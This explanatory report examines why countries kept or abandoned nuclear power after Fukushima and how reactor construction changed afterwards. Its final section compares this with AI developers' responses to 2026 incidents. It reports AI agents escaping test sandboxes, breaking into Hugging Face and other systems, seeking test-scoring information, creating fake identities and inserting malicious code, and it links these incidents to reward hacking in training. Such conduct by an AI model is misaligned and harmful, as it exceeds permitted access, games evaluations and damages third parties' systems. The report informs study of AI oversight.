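In the United States, the finding of no imminent risk had been enough to keep reactors running. The German government received a similar finding but also considered how much risk the country should accept when it had alternatives. Engineers can say how a plant compares with Fukushima, but they cannot answer that broader question.

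### Switzerland, Italy and Japan

Switzerland had been preparing to build reactors on three sites. Its nuclear inspectorate checked the existing plants for immediate danger and reported favourably on 5 May 2011. energisch.ch (2012), an anti-nuclear group, complained that the inspectorate had treated Fukushima mainly as a case of underestimated tsunamis. The government still announced later that month that it would not replace the country's five reactors and hoped to close the last in 2034. According to Bellona (2011), the announcement came two days after Germany's government had proposed a 2022 deadline for its own reactors.

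In 2016 Swiss voters rejected a proposal to close each reactor after 45 years, and in 2017 they approved a law that banned new ones. The owner of the Mühleberg reactor closed it in 2019 for economic reasons. In August 2025 the government asked parliament to lift the ban.

Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990, following a referendum after Chernobyl. Silvio Berlusconi's government wanted to build new ones, and opponents had already collected the signatures for another referendum before the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The vote took place three months after the accident, and about 94% of those who voted rejected the plan. In October 2025 Italy's cabinet approved a bill to allow nuclear power again.

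Japan nearly committed to phasing out nuclear power, then reversed course. In June 2012 the government asked the public whether nuclear power should supply none, 15%, or 20–25% of the country's electricity in 2030. Nearly half the respondents in a government poll chose none. In September the government announced that it would aim for zero in the 2030s, but the cabinet never fully adopted the strategy. The governing party lost the election that December, and its successor dropped the goal. Restarts were still slow because each reactor needed the new regulator's approval and, in practice, local consent. By early 2026, 15 reactors had restarted, including one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's first restart since the accident. The government now wants nuclear power to supply about a fifth of Japan's electricity in 2040.

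### Four exits among 29 countries

Thirty countries had reactors in 2011, by the usual count, which includes Taiwan. Of the 29 other than Japan, four decided that year to phase out nuclear power, or to do so sooner than planned.

| Country | Decision in 2011 | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Closed eight reactors at once and set deadlines for nine | Closed the last three in April 2023 |
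| Belgium | Dropped the planned extension for its three oldest reactors | Closed five of seven reactors, but repealed the phase-out law in 2025 and will run the last two until 2035 |
| Switzerland | No new reactors; last closure expected in 2034 | Closed one of five; government proposes to lift the ban on new ones |
| Taiwan | No reactor to run beyond 40 years | Closed the last one in May 2025 |

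The four countries make up about 14% of the 29 and had 35 reactors, roughly 9% of those outside Japan. A narrower definition would count only Germany, the one country of the 29 that ordered working reactors to shut down immediately and permanently.

The count depends on a few judgements. It excludes Italy because Italy had no reactors to close. It includes Belgium because the government reversed its plan to run the three oldest reactors longer, though it extended one of them in 2012. South Korea would be a fifth case if the count went beyond 2011, because President Moon Jae-in announced a gradual phase-out in 2017. His successor cancelled it in 2022.

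### Dependence on nuclear power

A simple explanation is that countries kept their reactors if they needed them. The table compares this explanation with two others, earlier exit plans and elections, for the four countries that chose to give up nuclear power and six that kept it.

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity, 2010 | Exit plan before the accident | Next important election | Chose to leave in 2011? |
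|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 51% | Law of 2003 | None; parties were negotiating a coalition | Yes |
| Switzerland | 38% | None | Parliament, October 2011 | Yes |
| Germany | 28% | Law of 2002, weakened in 2010 | Large state, March 2011 | Yes |
| Taiwan | 19% | Legal goal set in 2002 | President, January 2012 | Yes |
| France | About 75% | None | President, spring 2012 | No |
| Sweden | 38% | Dropped in 2010 | Parliament, 2014 | No |
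| South Korea | 32% | None | Parliament and president, 2012 | No |
| United States | 20% | None | President, November 2012 | No |
| Russia | 17% | None | Parliament, December 2011 | No |
| India | 3% | None | Parliament, 2014 | No |

Countries that got similar shares of their electricity from nuclear power made different choices about whether to keep it. Switzerland and Sweden each got 38% from reactors, and Taiwan and the United States each got about a fifth. India got only 3% but planned 40 more reactors because it expected its demand for electricity to grow enormously.

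The difficulty of replacing nuclear power better explains how quickly a country phased it out. Germany had spare capacity and power lines to its neighbours, so it could close eight reactors in one spring. Taiwan has an isolated grid, and it waited until each reactor was 40 years old. Belgium got half of its electricity from nuclear power and could hardly shut it all down at once. Japan did go without any nuclear power for a time, and it managed partly by asking people to save electricity. Consumption in the Tokyo area fell by 16% in July and August 2011 compared with the previous summer.

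*Comparing electricity transitions*, by Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, makes a more careful version of this argument. It compares Germany and Japan from 1970 onwards, because they followed similar energy policies until the 1980s and then diverged. Electricity demand grew faster in Japan, which had little coal and no grid connections to other countries, so its governments kept building reactors. Germany had plenty of coal, its demand had levelled off, and no new reactor joined its grid after 1989. Its nuclear industry was already weak before any politician tried to end it. This explains well why Germany could give up nuclear power, but not why it acted in 2011, a few months after extending its reactors' lives.

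### Elections and party competition

The timing of Merkel's moratorium fits an electoral motive well. She announced it 13 days before the 27 March 2011 election in Baden-Württemberg, a rich German state. Her party, the Christian Democratic Union, had governed there for 58 years and was at risk of losing power to the Greens (Clean Energy Wire, *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out*, 2021), who won the election.

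If Merkel had wanted only to win the election in that one state, she could have let the reactors restart in June. Skea and colleagues suggest that party leaders also feared nuclear power would lose them later elections and rule out a future coalition with the Greens. Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou, announced that he would not extend reactors' operating lives two months before an election in which his main opponent promised a nuclear-free island by 2025.

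But France, the United States and South Korea all had presidential elections in 2012 and kept their reactors. François Hollande won in France after promising to cut nuclear power's share of electricity to 50% by 2025, which was far from a full exit, and a later government abandoned that deadline. An election seems to matter when the incumbent could lose to a party that wants to close reactors. No such party could win in the United States, and Russia's elections posed little threat to its government.

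*Crisis and Essence of Choice* (Chien 2014) compares Germany, France, Spain, Sweden, Italy and Switzerland, chosen because they responded differently. It combines a theory that policy stays stable until a burst of attention disrupts it with one about how institutions limit what politicians can do. It attributes the different responses to elections, past experience and institutional setting. All three explanations are plausible, and Italy's referendum is a good example of the last. But even if each factor were a simple yes or no, there would be eight possible combinations, so six countries are too few to tell which factors caused the differences.

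### Anti-nuclear movements and earlier exit plans

Germany had one of the strongest anti-nuclear movements in the world. In 1975, 28,000 people occupied a building site at Wyhl and stopped a nuclear plant from being built there. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, around 200,000 people demonstrated in Hannover and Bonn, and the movement helped found the Green Party a year later. By 2011, its supporters sat in parliaments and had helped write a nuclear phase-out law less than ten years earlier.

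In 2011, villagers and fishing communities in India began a long campaign against a nearly finished reactor at Kudankulam, on the southern coast. They delayed it, but the government sent in police and started the reactor in 2013. In Japan, according to Cherp and colleagues, protests had prevented the construction of more than half of the reactors planned before the accident. They conclude that anti-nuclear feeling was strong in both Japan and Germany, so it cannot explain why Germany took a different path. Skea and colleagues, however, rate the Japanese movement as weak. Both judgements can be right if many Japanese people disliked a reactor near their own town but few belonged to a national movement or party.

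Hoffman and Durlak (2016), in *The Shelf life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*, examined official reports on Fukushima from the United States, France and Germany. American and French officials treated the accident as a technical problem that better preparation could solve. German officials did too at first, but Hoffman and Durlak argue that three things then made the accident seem more relevant to Germany: a renewable energy industry was ready to replace nuclear power, protest groups effectively used the similarities between Germany and Japan, and the Ethics Commission delivered a clear moral message.

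The renewable industry is the most convincing of the three explanations. Merkel created the Ethics Commission after switching the reactors off, so its message helps explain why the closure became permanent but not why it began. The claim about similarity to Japan is hard to test. Skea and colleagues based their explanation of the German response on an earlier list of five factors, leaving out only cultural closeness to Japan because it had played little part in the debate.

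An earlier exit plan explains the decisions to leave nuclear power better than most of the other explanations, since three of the four countries that left had one. A government with such a plan can restore an old policy instead of inventing a new one, as Germany did when it reinstated the electricity quotas of 2002. Sweden does not fit this explanation, because it had an earlier plan and did not return to it. In June 2010 its parliament had voted by a majority of two to allow new reactors to replace old ones, which ended a phase-out policy dating from a 1980 referendum. Sweden was therefore in nearly the same position as Germany when the accident happened. Unlike Merkel's government, however, Sweden's had just won an election and did not face another for more than three years. Switzerland does not fit either, because it left without an earlier plan.

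### Regulators, opinion and distance

Skea and colleagues compared Britain, Germany and Japan, and rated each country high, medium or low on most of ten indicators, ratings they describe as subjective. They conclude that Britain carried on with nuclear power largely because people there worried less about nuclear risks and had confidence in the regulator. They also think Mike Weightman's quick, independent review helped prevent a decisive shift in opinion.

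Their own ratings make the point about the regulator hard to accept as a general rule. Britain and Germany both score high on independent regulation, the only one of the ten indicators on which they match. Any of the other nine could explain their different outcomes equally well. One indicator also seems to mix up cause and effect. Japan gets a "yes" for having phase-out plans, but before the accident it planned to increase nuclear power's share of electricity to at least 50%, so the rating can only refer to the 2012 decision.

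China, India and Russia all kept using nuclear power without a regulator as independent as Britain's, which further weakens the case that an independent regulator explains why governments continued. A trusted regulator probably makes it easier for a democratic government to defend that decision, but governments under less pressure to defend themselves can continue without one.

Public opinion is the explanation with the most data behind it. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analyses a survey of 23,331 people in 41 countries, conducted from 21 March to 10 April 2011. Interviewers asked people whether they supported nuclear power now and whether they had supported it before the earthquake. Support had fallen from 51% to 46.5%. The analysis excludes Japan, because it was directly hit, and Morocco, where support rose by an implausible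 20%.

The survey was conducted only after the accident, so the earlier figure is based on what respondents remembered of their old opinions. They had just answered questions about the disaster, which the authors think probably exaggerated the change. The true fall in the first month may have been even smaller than 4.5 points.

Differences between countries explained little of the change in support for nuclear power. Support fell just as much in countries with reactors as in those without, and the share of electricity from nuclear power made no difference. Support fell more in countries that were building reactors, but that effect disappeared without China and Russia. It also fell more in countries closer to Japan, which contradicted an earlier study of the same survey. That effect disappeared without China (with Hong Kong), South Korea and Vietnam, so distance mattered little beyond a few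 neighbours.

The level of public support for nuclear power fits government decisions much better than these changes in opinion do. Support fell by 14% in China and 12% in South Korea, two of the larger falls, and both countries kept building. Support had started at 84% and 87%, so large majorities still favoured nuclear power. In Britain, 36% supported building new reactors and 28% opposed it in the summer of 2011. In Germany, most people had disliked nuclear power for years, and Skea and colleagues report that the accident changed general attitudes only slightly.

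German expectations had also changed long before 2011. In 1991, 60% of Germans thought nuclear power would be a major energy source in 30 years, though only 26% wanted it to be. By 2004 only 26% expected it to be, as people who had tolerated reactors because they seemed necessary stopped believing they were needed.

Distance from Fukushima does not explain which governments kept nuclear power. South Korea, China and Russia are among Japan's closest neighbours and kept their programmes, while Germany, Belgium and Switzerland, which decided to phase theirs out, are thousands of kilometres away.

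### Why the timing mattered

None of these causes explains the decisions alone, but some seem to work in combination. Chien (2013), in *Policy Change or Policy Intractability in Post-Crisis Landscape?*, reached a similar view after comparing three governments that changed course (Switzerland, Taiwan and Italy) with three that did not (the United States, France and India). Chien also warns against treating a policy change as proof that a government has learned something. The United States kept its policy but learned enough to order portable pumps, while Italian voters changed their country's policy when it had no reactors to inspect.

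In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon described how such causes combine. He studied how subjects reach the top of the U.S. federal government's agenda and saw three processes that mostly run separately: people notice problems, specialists develop solutions, and political conditions change through elections or shifts in the public mood. A "policy window" opens when a new problem or a political change gives supporters of a solution a chance to connect all three. The window soon closes, so a solution that nobody has prepared usually comes too late.

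Germany fits this account closely. Fukushima supplied the problem, the 2002 law supplied a finished solution, and the Greens' success supplied the political pressure. The process took 108 days from the moratorium to the Bundestag vote. In the United States, the accident drew attention to the same problem, but no important politician was proposing closure as the solution. The available solutions were vents, pumps and the task force's new framework, and too few commissioners supported the framework for it to survive.

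Kingdon's account is easier to apply after a decision than before it. The three processes are easy to find in Germany now that we know it left nuclear power, but in early 2011 Sweden would also have looked like a good candidate to leave. South Korea's 2017 announcement is another problem for the account, because it came six years after Fukushima and followed the impeachment of a president over corruption. Kingdon can explain it as a window opened by politics rather than by a disaster, but a theory that allows for both does little to predict the effect of a disaster.

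Daniel Nohrstedt, a Swedish political scientist, put more weight on politicians' interests. His 2008 article on Swedish nuclear policy after Chernobyl found that short-term political interests strongly influenced how party leaders responded. In 1988 Sweden decided to close two reactors early, in 1995 and 1996, but it dropped those dates in 1991, when unemployment and electricity prices had become more pressing. A government that acts for such reasons can reverse its decision when its interests change, as Japan, Belgium and South Korea later did.

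Germany is the main evidence on the other side. All the major parties supported the 2011 phase-out law, so no party stood to gain much by repealing it, and the utilities stopped planning for a reversal. Merkel may well have acted for short-term reasons, but the phase-out lasted because the parties agreed on it.

### What the countries that carried on cannot show

A study of governments that reviewed their reactors and resumed can explain how they did it, but not how likely they were to do something else. If someone examines ten countries chosen because they kept nuclear power, none of the ten will have abandoned it, and this would be just as true if 14 countries had abandoned it in 2011 instead of four. Half the countries in Chien's 2013 study changed their policy, but the study was designed to include three that did and three that did not, so that share doesn't show how often governments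 change course.

The same mistake can affect conclusions about causes. Even if every country that kept nuclear power had an experienced regulator, this would be evidence that experienced regulators prevent closures only if the countries that closed their reactors lacked one, and Germany had one.

Counting all 29 countries avoids selecting them by how they responded, but their decisions were not all independent. Switzerland announced its exit within days of the news from Germany, and three of the four countries that chose to leave nuclear power are in western Europe, where politicians watch one another closely. If Merkel had waited for the European stress tests, fewer than four countries might have left.

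The 29 countries were also a selected group, because all of them had kept or started nuclear power despite Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Austria had finished a reactor in the 1970s but voted in 1978 never to switch it on, and Italy had closed its plants after Chernobyl, so neither had reactors to close in 2011. Some of the governments most likely to give up nuclear power after an accident were therefore already excluded from the count. The rest had decades of investment to protect and regulators who had dealt with two earlier disasters. Four in 29 is a fair measure of how established nuclear countries reacted to a third major accident, but it is probably too low for countries facing the first disaster of a new technology.

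## What the accident changed in reactor building worldwide

Of the 29 countries outside Japan that had reactors in 2011, only four decided that year to give them up. But builders around the world started work on 16 new reactors in 2010 and have not matched that number in any year since. It is hard to say how much of the drop is due to Fukushima.

### Starts and closures since 2005

The table mostly follows the reactor counts in the IAEA's annual *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World*, with industry figures for the latest years. Starts are construction starts, and capacity is net capacity at the end of the year.

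| Year | Starts | In China | Elsewhere | Closures | In Japan | Capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 368 |
| 2006 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 370 |
| 2007 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 372 |
| 2008 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 372 |
| 2009 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 371 |
| 2010 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 375 |
| 2011 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 13 | 4 | 369 |
| 2012 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 373 |
| 2013 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 372 |
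| 2014 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 376 |
| 2015 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 383 |
| 2016 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 391 |
| 2017 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 392 |
| 2018 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 397 |
| 2019 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 5 | 392 |
| 2020 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 393 |
| 2021 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 390 |
| 2022 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 394 |
| 2023 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 392 |
| 2024 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 398 |
| 2025 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 400 |

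Sources differ by one or two reactors in their counts of construction starts in some years. For 2025, the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) gives nine starts in China and two in Russia, while the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) gives nine in China and one in Russia.

Construction starts worldwide fell from 50 reactors in 2006–2010 to 32 in 2011–2015 and 25 in 2016–2020, then recovered to 46 in 2021–2025. Nearly all of the first drop was in China, where starts fell from 29 to 13. Japan began building two reactors in 2006–2010 and has begun none since. The rest of the world began building 19 reactors in 2006–2010 and the same number in 2011–2015.

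That last comparison understates the accident's effect. Reactors take years to plan, and companies had committed to many of the 19 later starts before March 2011, including the four in the United Arab Emirates and the four in the United States. The effect on new decisions would show up later. Starts outside China and Japan fell to 14 in 2016–2020 and 13 in 2021–2025, although by then there were many other reasons not to build.

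Reactor closures rose more clearly. Owners closed 15 reactors in the six years before 2011 and 95 in the fifteen years from 2011. Of those 95, 22 were in Japan and 17 in Germany. Many of the other 56 were old or losing money, and some would have closed anyway.

### The fleet without China and Japan

In October 2026, the World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* listed 443 reactors with a total capacity of 406 GW. The world had 441 reactors totaling 375 GW at the end of 2010, so capacity grew by 8% in almost sixteen years.

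| Capacity (GW) | End of 2010 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10 | 65 |
| Japan | 47 | 32 |
| Everywhere else | 318 | 309 |
| **World** | **375** | **406** |

Outside China and Japan, the fleet shrank slightly. Germany's closures took away about 20 GW, so the remaining countries together added about 11 GW.

The figure for Japan includes reactors that have not run since the accident. Fewer than half of the country's 33 remaining reactors have restarted. The IAEA now leaves out such idle reactors, which mostly explains why Nuclear News' *IAEA again raises global nuclear power projections* gives a global capacity of 377 GW for the end of 2024, while the World Nuclear Association gives 398 GW. By the IAEA's count, the world had about as much working nuclear capacity in 2024 as in 2010.

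Output has recovered better. The World Nuclear Association reports that reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, after sharp falls in 2011 and 2012. But other sources of electricity grew faster, so nuclear power's share has fallen from around 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9% now.

Construction is also concentrated in fewer countries. China has almost half of the reactors being built, and according to the IEA, 94% of the reactors on which construction began over the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers* (2026), from the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, whose editors are anti-nuclear, counted 11 countries building reactors at the start of 2026, five fewer than two years earlier. China is therefore the main reason global construction starts are back above their 2006–2010 average.

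### What forecasters expected

The IAEA publishes a low and a high projection of nuclear capacity each year. In 2010 it projected 546 to 803 GW for 2030. In its 2011 projections, the first after the accident, it lowered this range to 501 to 746 GW, a cut of 8% at the low end and 7% at the high end.

An IAEA summary shows that by about 2019 the agency had cut its high projection for 2030 to 496 GW, which is below its low projection from 2010. Only 57 GW of the 307 GW cut came in the first year. Some of the later cuts also reflect Fukushima, because in 2011 nobody knew how slowly Japan would restart its reactors. But POWER's *A Nuclear Status and Trend Overview* reports that by 2013 the agency was also citing cheap natural gas and the growth of renewable energy.

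World nuclear capacity in 2030 will almost certainly fall below the range projected in 2010, and even the low projection from 2011 now looks too high. The World Nuclear Association expects reactors now under construction to add 54 GW (gross) by 2030 to an operating fleet of 423 GW (gross), for a total of 477 GW before any closures. A large reactor not under construction by late 2026 is unlikely to be running by 2030.

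The gap between the 2010 projections and the outcome is still not a good measure of the accident's effect, because the projections relied partly on governments' plans, and governments had announced many reactors. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) reports that at the end of 2010 the United States had plans for 22 reactors and Russia for 38. The United States went on to start four, and Russia has started fewer than ten at home.

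Forecasters have since become more optimistic. The IAEA's high projection for 2050 rose from 715 GW in about 2019 to 992 GW in 2025.

### How Csereklyei measured earlier accidents

The effect of an accident is easier to isolate by comparing many countries over many years while allowing for other influences. The economist Zsuzsanna Csereklyei did this for 31 countries with nuclear power between 1965 and 2009. She tested whether three accidents affected how much reactor capacity each country started building each year: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and a 1969 meltdown in a small experimental reactor at Lucens in Switzerland.

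The model represents each accident as a switch that is off (0) before the accident and on (1) afterwards. Earlier studies left the switch on for the same number of years in every country, or until their data ended. Csereklyei let it turn off at a different time in each country, because India might recover from Chernobyl sooner than Germany. The switch could stay on for 1 to 41 years for Lucens, 1 to 31 for Three Mile Island and 1 to 24 for Chernobyl, which gives 30,504 combinations. For each country she could test, she ran every combination and kept the one that fitted best by a standard criterion that penalises complexity.

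She then put the countries together in one equation. Its main version, with S for the megawatts started, E for energy consumption and the coefficients she estimated, is:

log(S + 1) = country constant + 0.37 × log(last year's S + 1) + 0.37 × log(last year's E) + 0.34 × Lucens − 0.02 × Three Mile Island − 0.82 × Chernobyl

The coefficient for Three Mile Island is practically zero, while the one for Chernobyl is large and statistically significant. Csereklyei concluded that Chernobyl reduced construction worldwide but Three Mile Island did not. Three Mile Island had a strong effect within the United States that lasted until her data ended in 2009. The first 0.37 reflects what she calls a lock-in effect, meaning that countries already building reactors tended to keep building them.

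The direction of the Chernobyl effect is clearer than its size. Csereklyei says that without the accident there would have been 82% more new capacity, but a coefficient of −0.82 in an equation with logarithms usually implies 127% more. Neither percentage means much here, because in more than half of the cases the country started no reactors that year. To handle those zeros, the equation adds 1 to the capacity started, in megawatts, before taking the logarithm. A year without a start then scores 0 and a year with one 1,000-megawatt start scores 6.9, so a fall of 0.82 is equivalent to cutting the chance of such a start by about 12 percentage points, or roughly one reactor fewer per country every eight years. When she added a downward trend over time, the effect fell by a third.

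In *Measuring the Impact of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, Csereklyei (2014) chose the length of each switch because it fitted the data, then tested the switches on the same data, which tends to make an effect look more certain than it is. She acknowledges that some of the individual results are clearly coincidences. Lucens appears to have depressed building in China until 2004, and Chernobyl appears to have increased it in Japan. With a stricter test and the time trend included, she estimates a 6% chance of seeing so large a Chernobyl effect by luck, just above the usual 5% threshold.

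The result on recovery is plausible but should also be interpreted with care. The Chernobyl effect ended in China by 1995, in India by 1999 and in South Korea by 2005, but it lasted to the end of the data in Belgium, Canada, France and Germany. France was already getting about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors in the mid-1980s and sometimes had more capacity than it could use, so it would have built fewer reactors after 1986 even without Chernobyl.

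### The 72 and 90 percent figures

People who warn about the effects of accidents often cite much larger ones. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that Three Mile Island was associated with a 72% decline in reactor construction globally, and that countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl. These numbers appear to come from the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann.

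Fuhrmann (2012), in *Splitting Atoms*, studied what made 129 countries more or less likely to build a nuclear plant from 1965 to 2000. He found that major accidents substantially reduced the probability, especially in democracies and in countries that had not invested in nuclear energy before. The effect was significant for both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

His percentages therefore describe changes in probability, so a 72% reduction does not mean that construction fell by 72%. If a typical country had a 2% chance of starting a plant in a given year, a 72% reduction would lower it to about 0.6% and a 90% reduction to 0.2%. Most of the 129 countries never built a reactor, so their chances could fall a lot with little effect on the world total.

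Several differences in method help explain why Fuhrmann found an effect of Three Mile Island outside the United States and Csereklyei did not.

- Fuhrmann included countries without nuclear power, where he found some of the strongest effects. Csereklyei's 31 countries all had civil nuclear programmes.
- Fuhrmann looked at whether a country built, while Csereklyei looked at how many megawatts it started.
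- Csereklyei allowed for energy consumption, which she says earlier studies had not tested.
- Her data run nine years longer and include the start of China's building boom.

Timing matters most for Three Mile Island because worldwide construction starts began to fall in 1977, two years before the accident. Inflation and high interest rates had made reactors expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. A simple before-and-after comparison attributes some of the fall in starts to the accident. But Csereklyei left out most American plants that their owners abandoned during construction, which makes building before the accident look smaller than it was and could hide part of the decline. Her conclusion that the effect was mainly American seems closer to the truth, but neither study settles the question.

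Neither study measures the effect of Fukushima, because their data end in 2000 and 2009, but both include predictions about it. Csereklyei expected a lasting fall in construction in Japan and was unsure about other countries, and this forecast has been accurate so far. Fuhrmann doubted that there would be a true nuclear renaissance, and outside China there has not been one. His finding that accidents deter newcomers fits the years since Fukushima less well. The Japanese industry body JAIF (2026) lists ten reactors under construction in Egypt, Turkey and Bangladesh, three countries that had no operating reactor. The United Arab Emirates and Belarus have also started and finished their first plants since the accident. Few of these newcomers are secure democracies, which does fit the other part of his finding.

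### Gas, demand and late projects

The NEA's 2017 study tried to separate the accident's effects from those of electricity markets, financing, and competition from gas, coal and renewables. It reviewed countries one at a time, without a statistical model. According to Dalton (2017), in *NEA Report Examines Impact Of Fukushima On Global Energy Policies*, the study concluded that the accident ultimately caused little direct change to energy policy outside Japan. Countries committed to nuclear power kept that commitment, while those already planning to leave it did so faster.

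The study also found that countries' projections of nuclear capacity had fallen since 2007–2011. The two findings are compatible, since a government can keep its policy while companies build less than it hoped. Russia, for example, remained strongly in favour of nuclear power but cut its projections because it needed less electricity than expected and could not easily pay for so many reactors at once.

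Cheap gas probably did more than the accident to stall the revival of nuclear power in the United States, since the US regulator kept granting licences. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Why Some Nations Choose Nuclear Power* attributes the stall to both together. New drilling techniques cut the average price of natural gas from about $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to less than $3 in 2012, and most of that drop happened before the accident. Demand for electricity was also weak, with Americans using hardly more in 2019 than in 2010.

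Construction overruns then discouraged the companies that were still interested. The reactor begun at Flamanville, France, in 2007 was supposed to cost €3.3 billion and take about five years. It cost around €13 billion and joined the grid in December 2024. In the United States, the owners of the two new reactors at Summer abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The two at Vogtle cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. In 2019, Hitachi suspended its plans for a new plant in Britain because it could not agree on financing with the government.

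Flamanville was already late before March 2011, so overruns did not begin with Fukushima. But the accident's effects can't be fully separated from other causes. Stricter requirements raise costs, lenders charge more when they think a government might change its policy, and Japanese manufacturers lost their home market. Some reactors that companies cancelled for financial reasons might have gone ahead without the accident. The NEA could count only the effects that governments acknowledged in their policies, so its conclusion probably understates the total.

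### How many reactors did the accident cost?

A rough calculation shows how uncertain the answer is. It compares the number of reactors that builders began constructing between 2011 and 2020 with two guesses at how many they would have begun without the accident. The lower guess is 10 a year, the average for 2006–2010, and the higher is 16 a year, the 2010 level. Cheap gas, weak demand and overruns explain some of the shortfall in either case, so the last two rows show the result if the accident caused a quarter or three-quarters of it.

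| Starts, 2011–2020 | At 10 a year | At 16 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 100 | 160 |
| Actual | 57 | 57 |
| Missing | 43 | 103 |
| Missing in China | 34 | 76 |
| Lost if the accident caused a quarter | 11 | 26 |
| Lost if the accident caused three-quarters | 32 | 77 |

The estimates range from 11 to 77 reactors, or about 2% to 17% of the number in the world today. None of the four assumptions is absurd. Construction starts rose every year from 2005 to 2010, so a builder could reasonably have expected at least 16 a year, but officials in Beijing were already being advised to slow down.

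The lower baseline is more believable, because a boom that depends so heavily on one country rarely stays at its peak for a decade. But the lowest estimate, 11 missing starts, is probably too low. China started four reactors in 2011 and 2012 and would have started 19 at its earlier pace, so the approval freeze alone accounts for about 15 missing starts. The total could be as low as 11 only if China postponed some of these reactors and built them later in the decade. A range of 15 to 35 missing starts seems reasonable, though it depends more on judgement than on measurement.

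On the lower baseline, about four-fifths of the missing construction starts are in China, and only five are outside China and Japan. The largest shortfall was therefore in a country that had inspected its plants and lifted its freeze within 19 months of the accident.

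## How companies and governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI systems that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Other developers soon disclosed their own incidents. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic stopped parts of their work, added safeguards and restarted, much as most countries with reactors did after Fukushima. But the companies mostly made these decisions themselves, whereas governments had called for the reviews in 2011.

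### Agents that left their test environments

The systems were agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by running programs and using other software. Developers test them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. Most of the agents ran on frontier models, which are among the most capable yet built. The testers had often reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

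According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several models got around the controls meant to keep them offline during a cybersecurity test. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly after information about how the test was scored.

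OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. In the weeks before, it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models' instructions said they had no internet connection, but a test environment run by an outside organisation had an open one by mistake, so the models did not have to break out.

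The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident on 4 August. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports 19 such actions in the institute's tests, two of them by an OpenAI model. They included attempts to create fake identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project.

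Meta reported similar escapes in its own testing, and Google disclosed a breach. Agents also reached the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents by late October. No developer has reported an injury, whereas Fukushima forced more than 100,000 people out of their homes.

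OpenAI and Anthropic partly blamed reinforcement learning, according to Fortune (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and it can learn to cheat to get it. Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 environments known to reward cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree.

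If that explanation is right, better sandboxes fix only part of the problem, because they don't correct bad habits learned in training. Those habits are more like a design flaw shared by every reactor of one type than a badly placed switchboard, which a plant owner can move.

### What the companies stopped

| Company and trigger | What stopped | What continued | Stated condition for restarting | Length |
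|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Some other research, under new controls | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: the breach, and the hacking ability of its next model, Astra | Its largest planned training run | Smaller training runs and tests | Tested safeguards and more evidence that models behave as intended | Until 28 August |
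| OpenAI: an agent's escape on 20 September | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models with tools | Work on less capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | 11 days |
| Anthropic: the July and August incidents | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Other evaluations | Real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes and rules for outside testers | Running again by 31 August |
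| Anthropic: the same incidents | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Other training | Automatic detection of escape attempts, with manual review for some | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models in research from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company then decided for each project whether the work could safely resume. The two-week training pause gave the company time to attack its own research environments to find weak points.

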